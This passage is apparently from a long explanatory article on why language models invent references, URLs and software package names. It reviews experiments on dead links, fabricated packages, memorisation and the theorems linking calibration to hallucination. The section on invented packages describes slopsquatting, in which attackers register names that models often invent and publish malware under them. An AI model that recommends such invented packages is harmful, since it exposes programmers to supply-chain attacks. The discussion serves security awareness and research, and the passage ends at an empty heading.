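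In a second experiment, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions written by experts in 32 fields. Of the 168,021 addresses they cited, 8.2% were dead. The rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Claude's rate varied more between fields and was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in medicine. Some of the dead addresses led to pages that once existed, so part of the variation may reflect how quickly websites in each field disappear.

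Rao and colleagues then gave the three models a tool called *urlhealth*, which requests an address and classifies it as live, dead with an archived copy, probably invented, or unknown. The models could check their own citations, replace the bad ones and check again. On 435 of the questions, the share of dead addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude.

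The improvement is real but probably smaller than this. In a separate breakdown in the same paper, 0.6% of GPT-5.1's addresses are "dead" and another 1.8% are "probably invented", a total of 2.4%. The tool also failed to classify 10% to 20% of addresses, often because a site blocked automated visits. When the researchers opened 600 unclassified addresses in a real browser, 11% were dead. If that share holds for the final answers, each model's rate rises by one or two percentage points.

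A model also has to respond sensibly when the tool rejects an address. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, in some cases through 14 rounds of correction. At the end, 7.5% of its addresses still didn't work.

### Invented software packages

Programmers rely on *packages*, pieces of shared code that they install by name from a public registry. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Most package names describe what the package does, so a model can easily construct a plausible one. But as with slugs, few of the possible names are in use, so a constructed name often matches no existing package.

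Spracklen and colleagues, in *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), had 16 models write 576,000 samples of code and list the packages needed to run them. Of the 2.23 million packages the models named, 19.7% did not exist. The rate averaged 5.2% for OpenAI's models and 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different names.

To see whether these names were random errors, the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same false name appeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none of them for 39%. For the remaining 18%, it appeared in some of the runs.

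The invented package names that appeared in all ten runs must have been very probable answers to their prompts, since a name with a 90% chance of appearing in each run would appear in all ten only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). So a model can give the same name every time without having learned it from any real package.

Experiments that change how the software picks tokens support the same conclusion. When Spracklen and colleagues restricted the choice to the more probable tokens, the rate of invented names rose slightly. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages the models named were invented. Always choosing the most probable token reduced this only to 19.3%. Retrieval, which adds relevant text to the prompt, reduced it to 11.5%.

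A false name that recurs for one prompt doesn't necessarily appear for many others. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) examined code that chatbots wrote for real users and found that none of the names that occur in hundreds of samples were invented. Recurring false names seem to be tied to particular requests. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) offers some support for this, since it found that 52% to 57% of invented names across four models were close in meaning to a word in the prompt. But many real package names would probably pass that test too, because they also describe a task.

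Different models sometimes invent the same name. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the prompts from Spracklen and colleagues on five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Of the 2,282 names that at least one model invented, 104 came from all five. In the 2024 experiment by Spracklen and colleagues, 81% of the invented names came from only one model each.

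Five models would almost never agree on an arbitrary name by chance, so something must lead them to the same one. Churilov suggests two possible causes. The models may recall a package's informal name from tutorials and documentation, or they may complete a pattern by extending a naming convention to cases where it doesn't hold. The experiment can't separate these causes, because Churilov had no access to the training data.

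One of Churilov's examples fits the second explanation well. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote code that used two packages for exporting monitoring data. "@opentelemetry/exporter-metrics-otlp-http" exists, but "@opentelemetry/exporter-trace-jaeger" does not. The invented name follows the pattern of the real one, with the kind of data after "exporter" and the format or receiving system at the end.

The five newer models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned. Churilov concludes that they match the best commercial models of 2024, but the two studies collected names differently. Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked the models to list packages, while Churilov took names from installation commands and code. The name that Python code uses for a package can differ from its name in the registry, and an earlier version of Churilov's analysis counted many such names as invented. Correcting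 this and other errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

All of these rates concern names that a model introduced on its own. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) calls this *natural* hallucination and distinguishes it from *induced* hallucination, in which the user's request already contains a false name. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested the induced kind by asking 17 models for help with an npm package that doesn't exist, and 16 treated it as real. Given the name, DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an installation command, a list of options and a security tip.

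Unlike most fabricated references, an invented package name can become real, because anyone can register it. An attacker can register a name that models often invent, publish malicious code under it and wait for programmers to install it. Security researchers call this *slopsquatting*. Churilov found that people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names within about six months. At least one of these packages contained malware, though some of the others may be harmless or defensive.

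A registry check done after such a registration would count the name as real, although the model could not have learned it from the package. Churilov avoided this error by comparing each package's creation date with the time the model wrote the name. *Importing Phantoms* likewise counts a package as hallucinated if it first appeared after the model's training data ends. A check can also wrongly count a remembered name as invented. At least 23 of the names that the five models suggested had once belonged to malicious packages, which the registries later removed, so those names may be correct memories.

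## How training teaches the form first and the facts later

Every citation in the training data helps a model learn what citations look like, but the model can learn a particular paper's page numbers only from citations of that paper. It should therefore learn the general form of a reference long before it learns most of the details. The clearest evidence for this order comes from a small model trained on invented biographies.

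### Three phases of learning

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues invented 64,000 people for *How do language models learn facts?* (2025). Each had a unique name and six attributes: date of birth, place of birth, university, major, employer and current city. A program drew every attribute at random, so a model could not infer one from another. It also wrote short biographies with one sentence per attribute, in random order. It had 25 ways of phrasing each sentence and, for each person, left five phrasings out of the training data. The researchers tested the model on those five, so memorising whole sentences wouldn't help it.

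The model was a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with eight layers and 44 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It trained on about two million biographies, with 32 for each person.

In every sentence, the name and the kind of attribute came before the attribute itself. The model could only guess how to complete "James Frida Zhu holds a degree in" unless it had stored Zhu's major. The researchers measured the model's *loss*, −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct value. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks.

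They compared this loss with a "no knowledge" baseline, the lowest average loss possible for a model that has learned how common each value is but nothing about individuals. For example, there were 100 equally common majors, so without information about the person, a model can do no better than give each major a probability of 1%, for a loss of −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6. This is the *entropy* of the attribute, a measure of how uncertain its value is. The same calculation for all six attributes gives a baseline of about 6.8.

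| Attribute | Possible values | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | about 75,000 | 11.2 |
| Place of birth | 800 | 6.7 |
| Current city | 800 | 6.7 |
| Employer | 500 | 6.2 |
| University | 200 | 5.3 |
| Major | 100 | 4.6 |
| Average | | 6.8 |

Early in training, the loss fell quickly to the baseline. By then the model had learned which cities and companies exist and where they belong in a sentence, but it almost never gave a person's attributes correctly.

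The loss then stayed at the baseline for a long time. When the researchers varied the population between 4,000 and 256,000 people, this plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the population. A likely reason is that a model must see several biographies of the same person before the data show that the attributes belong to that person, which takes about twice as long with twice as many people.

Finally, the loss dropped below the baseline, and the model began giving correct attributes for more and more people. The same three phases appeared with other model sizes, other training settings and even a different architecture.

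To find out what changed during the plateau, the researchers studied *attention*, the operation that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. The weights it gives those earlier tokens form an attention pattern. Earlier research suggests that recall needs attention at two points. First, attention gathers the parts of a name at the name's last token. The *feed-forward layers*, which process each token separately, then work like a lookup table from names to facts. Later, attention fetches the requested fact. Until the model learns this last step, training can't easily trace a wrong answer back to the name, so the lookup table improves very slowly.

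To test this, Zucchet and colleagues trained one model and saved copies of it along the way. They trained a second model from the same starting point, but made it use the attention patterns of one saved copy throughout. When that copy was from after the plateau, the second model learned without one. Copies from during the plateau helped more the later they were saved.

Attention patterns from very early in training were worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage, the model attended mostly to the words that showed which kind of attribute came next, and little to the person's name. It was completing a pattern, filling the blank according to its type and almost ignoring whose biography it was.

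The researchers also tested the model on 16,000 people who were not in its training data. A model can do no better than the baseline on these people. The model's loss stayed near the baseline until the plateau ended, then rose above it because the model had started to assign higher probability to particular values for people absent from its training data.

A simple calculation shows why such confidence raises the loss. Suppose a model gives half its probability to one major, chosen at random, and divides the other half equally among the remaining 99. Its average loss on strangers is

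0.01 × ln 2 + 0.99 × ln 198 ≈ 5.2

which is worse than the 4.6 it would get by treating all majors alike.

The model began to make overconfident errors about people who were not in its training data at about the same time as it began to recall facts about people who were. One plausible reason is that the lookup table returns something for any name, including a new name that resembles stored ones. The model was still less confident, on average, about people it had not seen than about people it had seen.

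### From biographies to citations

Applying this result to references is an inference, because Zucchet and colleagues did not train their model on citations. The title corresponds roughly to the name, and the journal, year and page numbers to the attributes. A model that had learned only the general statistics would write a well-formed reference with typical details, which is what a fabricated reference looks like.

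The attributes in the biographies were independent, while the fields of a citation are related, so a model using general statistics will get more details right in citations than in the biographies.

Some papers are also cited far more often than others, whereas most of the experiments gave every person the same number of biographies. In one exception, the model was trained on biographies of 128,000 people, with about 89 for each of 8,000 "celebrities" and about 11 for everyone else. After training, it was right about the celebrities, but it was right about the others only about half the time. Similarly, a large language model has probably stored the details of famous papers by the end of its training, but little beyond the general form of a citation for obscure ones.

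Some small models write references as if they had learned only the form. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics. Llama 3.2 1B, a model with one billion parameters, produced 215 references, of which only 22 could be verified. Eight of its nine references on political science were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B's 236 references had only 62 different first-author surnames, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. Both models had finished training, so their small size may be the cause, but their output fits the first phase of training well.

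### Citation counts and accuracy

If models store details through repetition, they should reproduce highly cited papers more accurately, because their details appear in more reference lists. Niimi tested this on the 100 references from GPT-4.1.

Niimi looked up how often other works had cited each real paper and used *cosine similarity* to measure how closely GPT-4.1's reference matched the true record. A small language model turns each text into a list of numbers, and two lists that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1. The measure is lenient, since a reference with invented co-authors, journal, volume and page numbers still scored 0.80.

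For 81 references to real papers, the correlation between similarity and the logarithm of the citation count was 0.75. The fitted line is

similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations)

It predicts a similarity of 0.33 for a paper with 10 citations, 0.52 for one with 90 and 0.75 for one with 1,200. Every tenfold increase in citations adds about 0.20, so going from 10 to 100 citations raises the predicted similarity as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

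Niimi also identifies two thresholds, neither of which marks a sudden change. At around 90 citations, GPT-4.1 supposedly begins to move from guessing to recall, and above about 1,200 it reproduces records almost word for word.

The figure of about 90 citations is the halfway point of an S-shaped curve that Niimi fitted to the similarities, after rescaling them so that the lowest was 0 and the highest was 1. Every such curve has a halfway point, and this one rises very gradually, from 0.24 at 10 citations to 0.92 at 10,000.

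The 1,200 figure comes from the least cited paper (1,248 citations) in a group with near-perfect similarity. GPT-4.1 could reproduce one paper's record at that level, but many papers with more citations came out worse. The fitted line doesn't reach 1 until about 20,000 citations. GPT-4.1 got the year and venue wrong for the 2020 paper on retrieval-augmented generation, which had 12,218 citations. Only 15 of the 100 references were entirely correct, although about half were to papers with more than 818 citations.

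Niimi's comparison of more and less cited papers also overstates the effect. Niimi scored each reference 0 if fabricated, 1 if corrupted and 2 if correct, and split the sample at the median of 818 citations. The upper group averaged 1.245 points and the lower group 0.725. But a paper that doesn't exist has no citations, so the 17 fabricated references were probably all counted as zero and placed in the lower group. The published averages fit this exactly. Without the fabricated references, the lower group would average about 1.09, and most of the gap would disappear. The correlation of 0.75 doesn't have this problem, because it covers only real papers.

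The correlation comes from one model and a small sample of computer science papers. GPT-4.1 also chose the papers, so the sample could include an obscure paper only if the model had stored something about it. The model would probably be less accurate on a typical paper with ten citations than the fitted line predicts.

Citation count only approximates how often a paper's reference appears in the training data. Niimi collected the counts in October 2025, but GPT-4.1's training data ended in June 2024, so the counts for recent papers include citations that could not have been in that data. An older citing paper may also be missing from the data, or appear in it several times.

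Smith and colleagues found the same general tendency in a much larger sample. They scored each reference from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance, and fitted a formula to the results of 16 models whose sizes are public:

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The table gives the formula's predictions for two model sizes.

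| Model size | Topic with 1,000 works | Topic with 1,000,000 works |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 405 billion parameters | 0.51 | 0.81 |

The formula explains 60% of the variation in quality. But S is an even rougher proxy for repetition than citation count, because new papers on a topic add new references for the model to learn as well as repeating old ones.

The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Across ten models, the papers that larger models recalled correctly generally had fewer citations. A threshold of 90 or 1,200 citations could therefore apply only to a particular model, even if the threshold were sharp.

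The difference between topics persists even in a very large model. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. The second topic is a severe test, since a list of ten good references would cover nearly a third of its works.

### Measuring repetition directly

Researchers who have a model's training data can count repetitions directly. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-Neo models the beginnings of passages from their training data and checked whether each model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. For passages that occurred between 2 and 900 times, the success rate rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of copies. Niimi's line has the same shape. A tenfold increase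 in model size raised the success rate by 19 percentage points.

Carlini and colleagues also measured how much of this success could come from completing patterns. They gave the same passages to GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on different data, and it completed about 6% of them. Most of those it completed were number sequences, repeated tokens or common phrases. A GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%, so most of its success must have come from memory.

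The largest GPT-Neo model completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of preceding text, and 65% when given 450. A request for papers on a topic usually provides much less context, so a model may fail to produce a reference it has stored.

Later work supports the logarithmic trend. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026), models trained in the usual left-to-right way gained less and less from each additional copy of a book excerpt, up to 128 copies.

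Exact continuation is a narrow test of what a model has stored, because people can express the same fact in many ways. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues used factual questions instead. For each question, they counted the training documents that mentioned both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

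The researchers also tested whether the documents caused the difference, since rare facts might simply be harder. They deleted all the relevant documents for a sample of questions and trained a new model on the rest. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, which is good evidence that the documents themselves matter.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) had even more control because they randomly chose how often each text would appear. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data between 0 and 256 times, and trained models on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Models trained on the larger set memorized a text less strongly from the same number of copies.

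Memorisation also depended on when the model saw the texts. When Wei and colleagues inserted them only during the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them. When they inserted them only during the last quarter, it memorised more than if the copies had been spread throughout. A model could therefore memorise two equally cited papers to very different degrees, depending on when it encountered them and how much other text it read.

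The biographies in this study also show that a model can store one detail of a text without the others, much as it can store a paper's title without its page numbers. Occupations, email addresses and long identification codes each followed a different pattern from the other details. When the smaller training set contained 16 copies of a biography, the larger model could identify almost any missing detail from the rest of the biography, but it was much less accurate when given only the name.

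When biographies appeared many times, the larger model recalled more from a name alone if it had trained on paraphrases instead of exact copies. A paper that many authors describe in their own words may therefore be easier to recall than one cited just as often but always in the same form.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) found thresholds of a different kind in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They studied relations such as the one between a country and its largest city. In some cases, a single linear formula can turn a model's hidden state for any country into its hidden state for the right city. Such formulas worked reliably once the pairs in a relation had appeared together in the training data about 1,000 times on average for a model with 7 billion parameters, 2,000 times for one with 6 billion and 4,000 times for one with 1 billion.

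The first of these numbers is close to Niimi's 1,200 citations, probably by coincidence. Merullo and colleagues averaged over whole relations and measured how a model represents facts, not whether it states them correctly. Their three thresholds also differ by a factor of four.

Large models probably lack repetition more than space. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on synthetic biographies and found that they could store nearly all of the facts if they had at least one parameter for every 1.8 bits of information. If a reference contains about 200 bits, then 100 million references would need

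100,000,000 × 200 / 1.8 ≈ 11 billion parameters

The largest models have far more than that, although they must store much besides references. But Allen-Zhu and Li showed their models each fact 1,000 times, and few papers are cited nearly that often.

### How similar records merge

A model can get even a highly cited paper wrong when other papers resemble it. GPT-4.1, for example, invented the title "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives". Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020, and other authors have written surveys with similar titles. The 2020 article alone had 19,612 citations. All of these surely appeared many times in GPT-4.1's training data, yet the model mixed them up.

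Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, reproduced a simple form of this error in controlled training. They trained models on pairs of invented token sequences that shared most of their tokens but had different endings. One sequence in each pair was 2 to 100 times as common as the other. Given the beginning of the rarer sequence, the models often wrote the ending of the more common one. The relative rate of this error rose linearly with the logarithm of the ratio of the two sequences' frequencies.

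The error was also more common when a smaller share of the tokens differed between the two sequences. If this carries over to citations, models should make this error most often with lesser-known papers that have nearly the same title and authors as a famous one.

A third result is that larger models made this error more often. This is harder to reconcile with other research, since both Carlini and colleagues and Smith and colleagues found that larger models remember more. Larger models may store more records but also generalise more strongly from common ones. The effect could also be specific to short, artificial sequences.

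Ordinary errors are less conclusive evidence that common facts displace rare ones. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that roughly 40% to 70% of the wrong answers to factual questions named something more popular than the correct answer. But about half would do so by chance if models picked wrong answers at random from things about as popular as the correct ones.

Niimi explains the merging of records with an analogy to *Hopfield networks*, a model of memory from 1982. A Hopfield network stores a set of patterns. Given an incomplete or noisy pattern, it moves towards the stored pattern that matches best. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, introduced a version that updates its state with the formula

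new state = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where wᵢ = exp(βsᵢ) / (exp(βs₁) + … + exp(βsₙ))

Each x is a stored pattern, and each s measures how well that pattern matches the current state. The number β controls how strongly the network favours the best match.

Suppose β is 10 and three stored records match the current state with scores of 0.90, 0.40 and 0.10. The first record gets a weight of 99%, so the network retrieves it almost perfectly. Now suppose the second record is very similar to the first and scores 0.85. The weights become 62%, 38% and almost zero, so the new state is a mixture of the first two records. Ramsauer and colleagues proved that if some patterns are similar to each other but far from the rest, the network can settle near their average instead of reaching any one pattern.

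They also showed that this formula is the same as the one for attention in transformers. This doesn't establish that references merge in this way, because attention normally combines information from the text that the model is currently processing. A reference recalled from training must come from the model's parameters, and much of that storage is probably in the feed-forward layers. Niimi presents the idea only as an analogy.

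*Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy* (2025) describes related networks in which new stable states appear between the stored patterns while the original patterns remain retrievable. These networks may fit better in one respect, because a language model that worked this way could cite a paper correctly in one answer and blend it with another in the next.

Smith and colleagues suggest a more general kind of interference. A model stores more facts than its hidden states have dimensions, so the facts have to overlap. In their account, a model recalls a fact when that fact's signal is stronger than the interference from other facts. Repetition strengthens the signal and a larger model has less interference, which would explain why both help, but they acknowledge that their data don't rule out other explanations.

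Blended references may not require merged memories. A model writes one token at a time, so it can begin with details from one record and continue with details from another. After "Generative Adversarial Nets", ending the title and adding ": A Review" may both be likely. Once GPT-4.1 had written the colon, it had to add a subtitle, even if it had stored every real paper separately. The finished citation would look the same whether or not the memories had merged.

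## Why a statistically accurate model still invents

Repetition largely determines which references a model can recall, but it doesn't explain why a model writes a false reference when it can't recall a real one. Three theorems suggest reasons, and all three hold even if the training data contains no errors.

### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) studies arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict. Its example is a post reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. A model can learn to compare any two numbers from enough examples, but it can't work out what Wilkins had for lunch that way.

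They assume an idealised setting in which training documents are independent samples from a source that never changes. Each document states at most one fact, and every stated fact is true. Plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber truths. After training, every statement the model hasn't seen is equally likely to be true. The model writes without a prompt.

The theorem depends on how many facts are missing from the training data. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate this from the data alone, called the *Good-Turing estimate*. If you remove one document at random, the chance that its fact appears nowhere else in the data is the share of documents whose fact occurs exactly once. The next document from the same source should behave much like the removed one, so this share also estimates the chance that the next document contains a new fact.

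The theorem also depends on *calibration*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. For a language model, Kalai and Vempala group statements by the probability the model assigns them. The model is calibrated if each group's total probability matches the group's share of real text. This is a weak requirement, since a model that assigned every possible statement the same probability would meet it.

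With a probability of at least 99%, the theorem gives

rate of invention ≥ M − C − 300R − 7/√n

Here M is the Good-Turing estimate, C is the model's miscalibration (zero if it is perfectly calibrated), R is the number of true statements divided by the number of false ones, and n is the number of training documents. Suppose that half of a million posts contain a fact that appears only once, that there are a million falsehoods for every truth, and that the model is perfectly calibrated. Then

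rate of invention ≥ 0.5 − 0 − 0.0003 − 0.007 ≈ 0.493

so nearly half of the posts the model writes must be false.

In this example, about half of all new posts report something absent from the training data. A model that only repeated its training data would give such posts no probability, so it would be badly calibrated. A calibrated model has to give about half its probability to unseen statements. Nearly all of these are false, and the model cannot distinguish the true ones.

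Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this relationship on film records with six fields: actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They used a simple model that predicts each field from the one before it. As the share of records that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records in the output rose from about 0% to about 50%.

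This supports the direction of the effect more than the exact formula, because miscalibration rose too. The model's design must also have caused some of the errors, because once the model has written the genre, it no longer has any information about the film and can add the year of any other film in that genre.

Miao and Kearns also made models miscalibrated on purpose. They trained T5-Small, a small language model, on invented biographies and repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in training. False statements fell by about 40%, probably because the model became overconfident about facts in its training data and generated other statements less often. But in two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current chatbots, late repetition increased false statements, while early repetition reduced them by 8% to 10%.

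An uncalibrated model can still invent things. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that, under much the same assumptions, a model that gives any probability to statements outside its training data will almost certainly give some to false ones. More training data alone doesn't solve this. A model has to go beyond its training data to write useful prose, but in principle it could do that while citing only references it has seen.

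### The exception for references

Kalai and Vempala don't think their theorem explains false references. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so most publications should appear in the training data more than once. Even a paper that nobody cites is often listed on its author's CV, on a university website and in several indexes. They make an exception only for very recent papers, and conclude that there is "no inherent statistical necessity to hallucinate reference titles". They suggest limited model capacity as another possible cause.

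This argument is plausible for most titles, but it is offered without supporting counts. It is weaker for rarely cited works, because the training data may include the index entry but not the CV, or neither. Developers also remove duplicate pages, which could eliminate some of the copies the argument relies on.

The Good-Turing estimate can also understate how many works are rare, because it counts mentions rather than works. Suppose 50 papers appear once each and another 50 appear 19 times each. Half of the papers appear only once, but they account for 50 of the 1,000 mentions, so the estimate is 5%. A model writing freely would mostly cite the well-known papers, but a user who asks about a niche topic may need the others. The 5% average may understate the risk of invented references for such requests.

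The argument is weaker still for details such as page numbers. A CV or a blog post can name a paper without giving its pages, so a page range will appear less often than the title. The theorem also covers several kinds of facts at once, each with its own share of facts seen only once. The minimum rate of invention could therefore be low for titles and much higher for page numbers.

Other details fit the theorem badly, because they are not arbitrary. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, object to the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They add a group of promising candidates, each with a probability of being true between α and β. When a model writes statements from this group, the expected ratio of true to false ones lies between

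α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β)

Uzunoglu and colleagues write about scientific discoveries, but the same reasoning applies to guessed fields in a reference. If a model has an even chance of guessing the right conference from a paper's topic, it will be right about once for every wrong answer. If it has a one in five chance of guessing the year, it will be right once for every four wrong answers.

But facts that appear only once in the training data can't be the main cause of false references, because models also fail on facts that appear many times. Niimi found that GPT-4.1 was unreliable on volume and page numbers even for famous papers. Thousands of reference lists cite those papers, so their page numbers must have appeared in the data repeatedly.

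Models also fail on less famous work that has probably appeared more than once in their training data. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked models to identify each computer scientist's field and name one of their real papers, systems, employers or co-authors. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not do this reliably for researchers with 10 to 50 citations.

In a controlled experiment, Pan and colleagues trained models on 400,000 invented profiles. For people who appeared four times, their largest model, with about 253 million parameters, was right only about 40% of the time, and a model with 7.2 million parameters was almost always wrong. None of these people appeared only once, so the theorem does not explain the errors.

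Kalai and Vempala are therefore probably right that their theorem does not apply to most titles, but a model may still never have learned some of those titles.

### Why writing is harder than judging

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that allows for other causes. They compare writing valid text with the simpler task of deciding whether a given text is valid or an error, which they call *Is-It-Valid*. Half of the test items are valid texts from the source of the training data, and half are errors chosen at random.

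Any language model can do this task. Let E be the number of possible errors. If the model gives a text a probability above 1/E, count that as a judgement of "valid", and otherwise as "error". Kalai and colleagues proved that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, is a simple measure of miscalibration. It compares the total probability that the model gives to texts above the threshold with the share of real text that they make up.

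The formula holds because both ways of misjudging a text lead to errors. If the model accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above 1/E and will sometimes write it. If it rejects a valid text, it gives that text too little probability, and the missing probability must go to other texts. Valid texts below the threshold can't absorb much of it, because there are few of them and each has a tiny probability. Calibration keeps it from going to texts above the threshold, so most of it goes to errors. The factor of two appears because errors and valid texts each make up half of the test.

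The same formula works for answers to questions, with V as the largest number of valid answers to any question and E as the smallest number of wrong ones. For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". If a perfectly calibrated model misjudges 10% of the test items, then

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × 0.10 − 2/364 ≈ 0.195

The result on facts seen only once is a special case. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This version covers questions and "I don't know" answers, neither of which the 2024 theorem included.

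A model may also judge badly because its design is too limited. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an old kind of model that predicts each word from only the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". Both openings end in "out of", so the model will be wrong at least half the time, however often it has seen both sentences.

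Limited capacity could cause false references in a similar way. If every model of a certain size misjudged at least 10% of references, then every calibrated model of that size would have to get nearly 20% wrong when writing them. Errors in the training data would make this worse, and that data now includes fabricated references from published papers.

But nobody seems to have measured how well models do on this test with references, so the theorem doesn't yet predict a rate. The result would also depend on which errors the test includes, because a random combination of authors, title and journal is easier to reject than a real paper with the wrong year.

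The theorem also covers only judgements based on the probability the model gives to a text. A model's hidden states could contain better information about whether a reference is real. Kalai and Vempala see no conflict here, since they expect even a superintelligent model to invent if its goal is to predict text.

Training tends to make base models calibrated. If a model gave too little total probability to texts above the threshold, raising that probability would improve its predictions, so training would tend to correct the error. But a system doesn't have to be calibrated. For example, a system that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would not be calibrated, and it would never invent anything.

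Post-training can make a model less well calibrated. On a multiple-choice exam, GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and colleagues attribute the inventions that remain after post-training largely to tests that reward guessing.

### Making the best use of too little memory

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, set aside the problem of missing facts. They assume that a model has seen every fact and can treat everything else as false, so with enough memory it would never make a mistake. They then ask what the model should do when it has less memory than that.

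They treat this as *membership testing*, the problem of deciding whether an item belongs to a stored set. Computer scientists were studying it long before language models existed. The *Bloom filter*, invented in 1970, recognises every item in a set without storing the items in full. In exchange, it wrongly accepts some items outside the set.

A simplified example shows where these errors come from. Suppose a program uses the text of each real reference to compute a storage slot and a 10-bit code, and saves only the code in that slot. To check a reference, it repeats the computation and compares the new code with the one saved in that slot. Real references always match, but about one in 1,024 false references also matches by chance, and the program can't distinguish those from real ones.

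Guo and Li proved that the best possible use of limited memory has the same pattern. In their setting, a model gives each claim a confidence x between 0 and 1. Its penalty is −ln x if the claim is true and −ln(1 − x) if it is false, so confident errors receive very large penalties. The facts are a very small, random subset of all plausible claims.

The least memory that a model needs per fact is the *KL divergence* between its confidences for facts and for non-facts, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For a given amount of memory, the lowest penalties come from giving every fact the same high confidence. Most non-facts get a confidence of zero, but a share q of them get exactly the same confidence as the facts. The memory this requires is

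bits per fact = log₂(1/q)

With 10 bits per fact, q is 1/1,024, or about 0.1%. If there are a million plausible false references for every real one, nearly 1,000 of them will still get the same confidence as the real one. Each additional bit halves that number.

In the simplified example, a false reference with a matching code looks exactly like a real one, so giving it a middling confidence would lower the confidence of real references too. For the same reason, any confidence cut-off that removed these errors would also reject the real references.

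A model needs less memory if it rejects some facts. By Guo and Li's formula for yes-or-no decisions, a model that rejected 20% of the facts could keep q at 1/1,024 with about 7.3 bits per fact instead of 10. But as the number of possible claims grows without limit, reducing q to zero takes unlimited memory unless the model rejects every fact.

The researchers tested the theory by training very small models to recognise 15,145 random strings of letters. As predicted, some false strings received the same high confidence as the real ones. A model with one parameter per string used only about 12% more memory than the theoretical minimum for its error rates. When the researchers put more weight on accepting real strings, the models also accepted more false ones.

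Another test used ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The researchers adjusted a tiny part of Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model, to train it to recognise 10,000 real ISBNs among false ones that had realistic opening digits and a valid check digit. In one run, the model stored about 3.44 bits per ISBN. With that much memory, even a perfectly efficient model would give about 9% (2^(−3.44)) of false ISBNs the same confidence as real ones.

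This result is the closest of the three to the problem of references, but the test differs from ordinary use in two important ways. Guo and Li showed their models false strings labelled as false, whereas ordinary text rarely labels false references. Their models also judged strings supplied to them, while a chatbot has to produce the reference itself and may never write most of the false ones it would accept.

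The theorem also treats all non-facts alike, so it predicts errors scattered randomly among them. But fabricated references usually fit the topic and often combine parts of related works, which suggests that models mix up similar records as well as running short of memory.

### How much memory references would need

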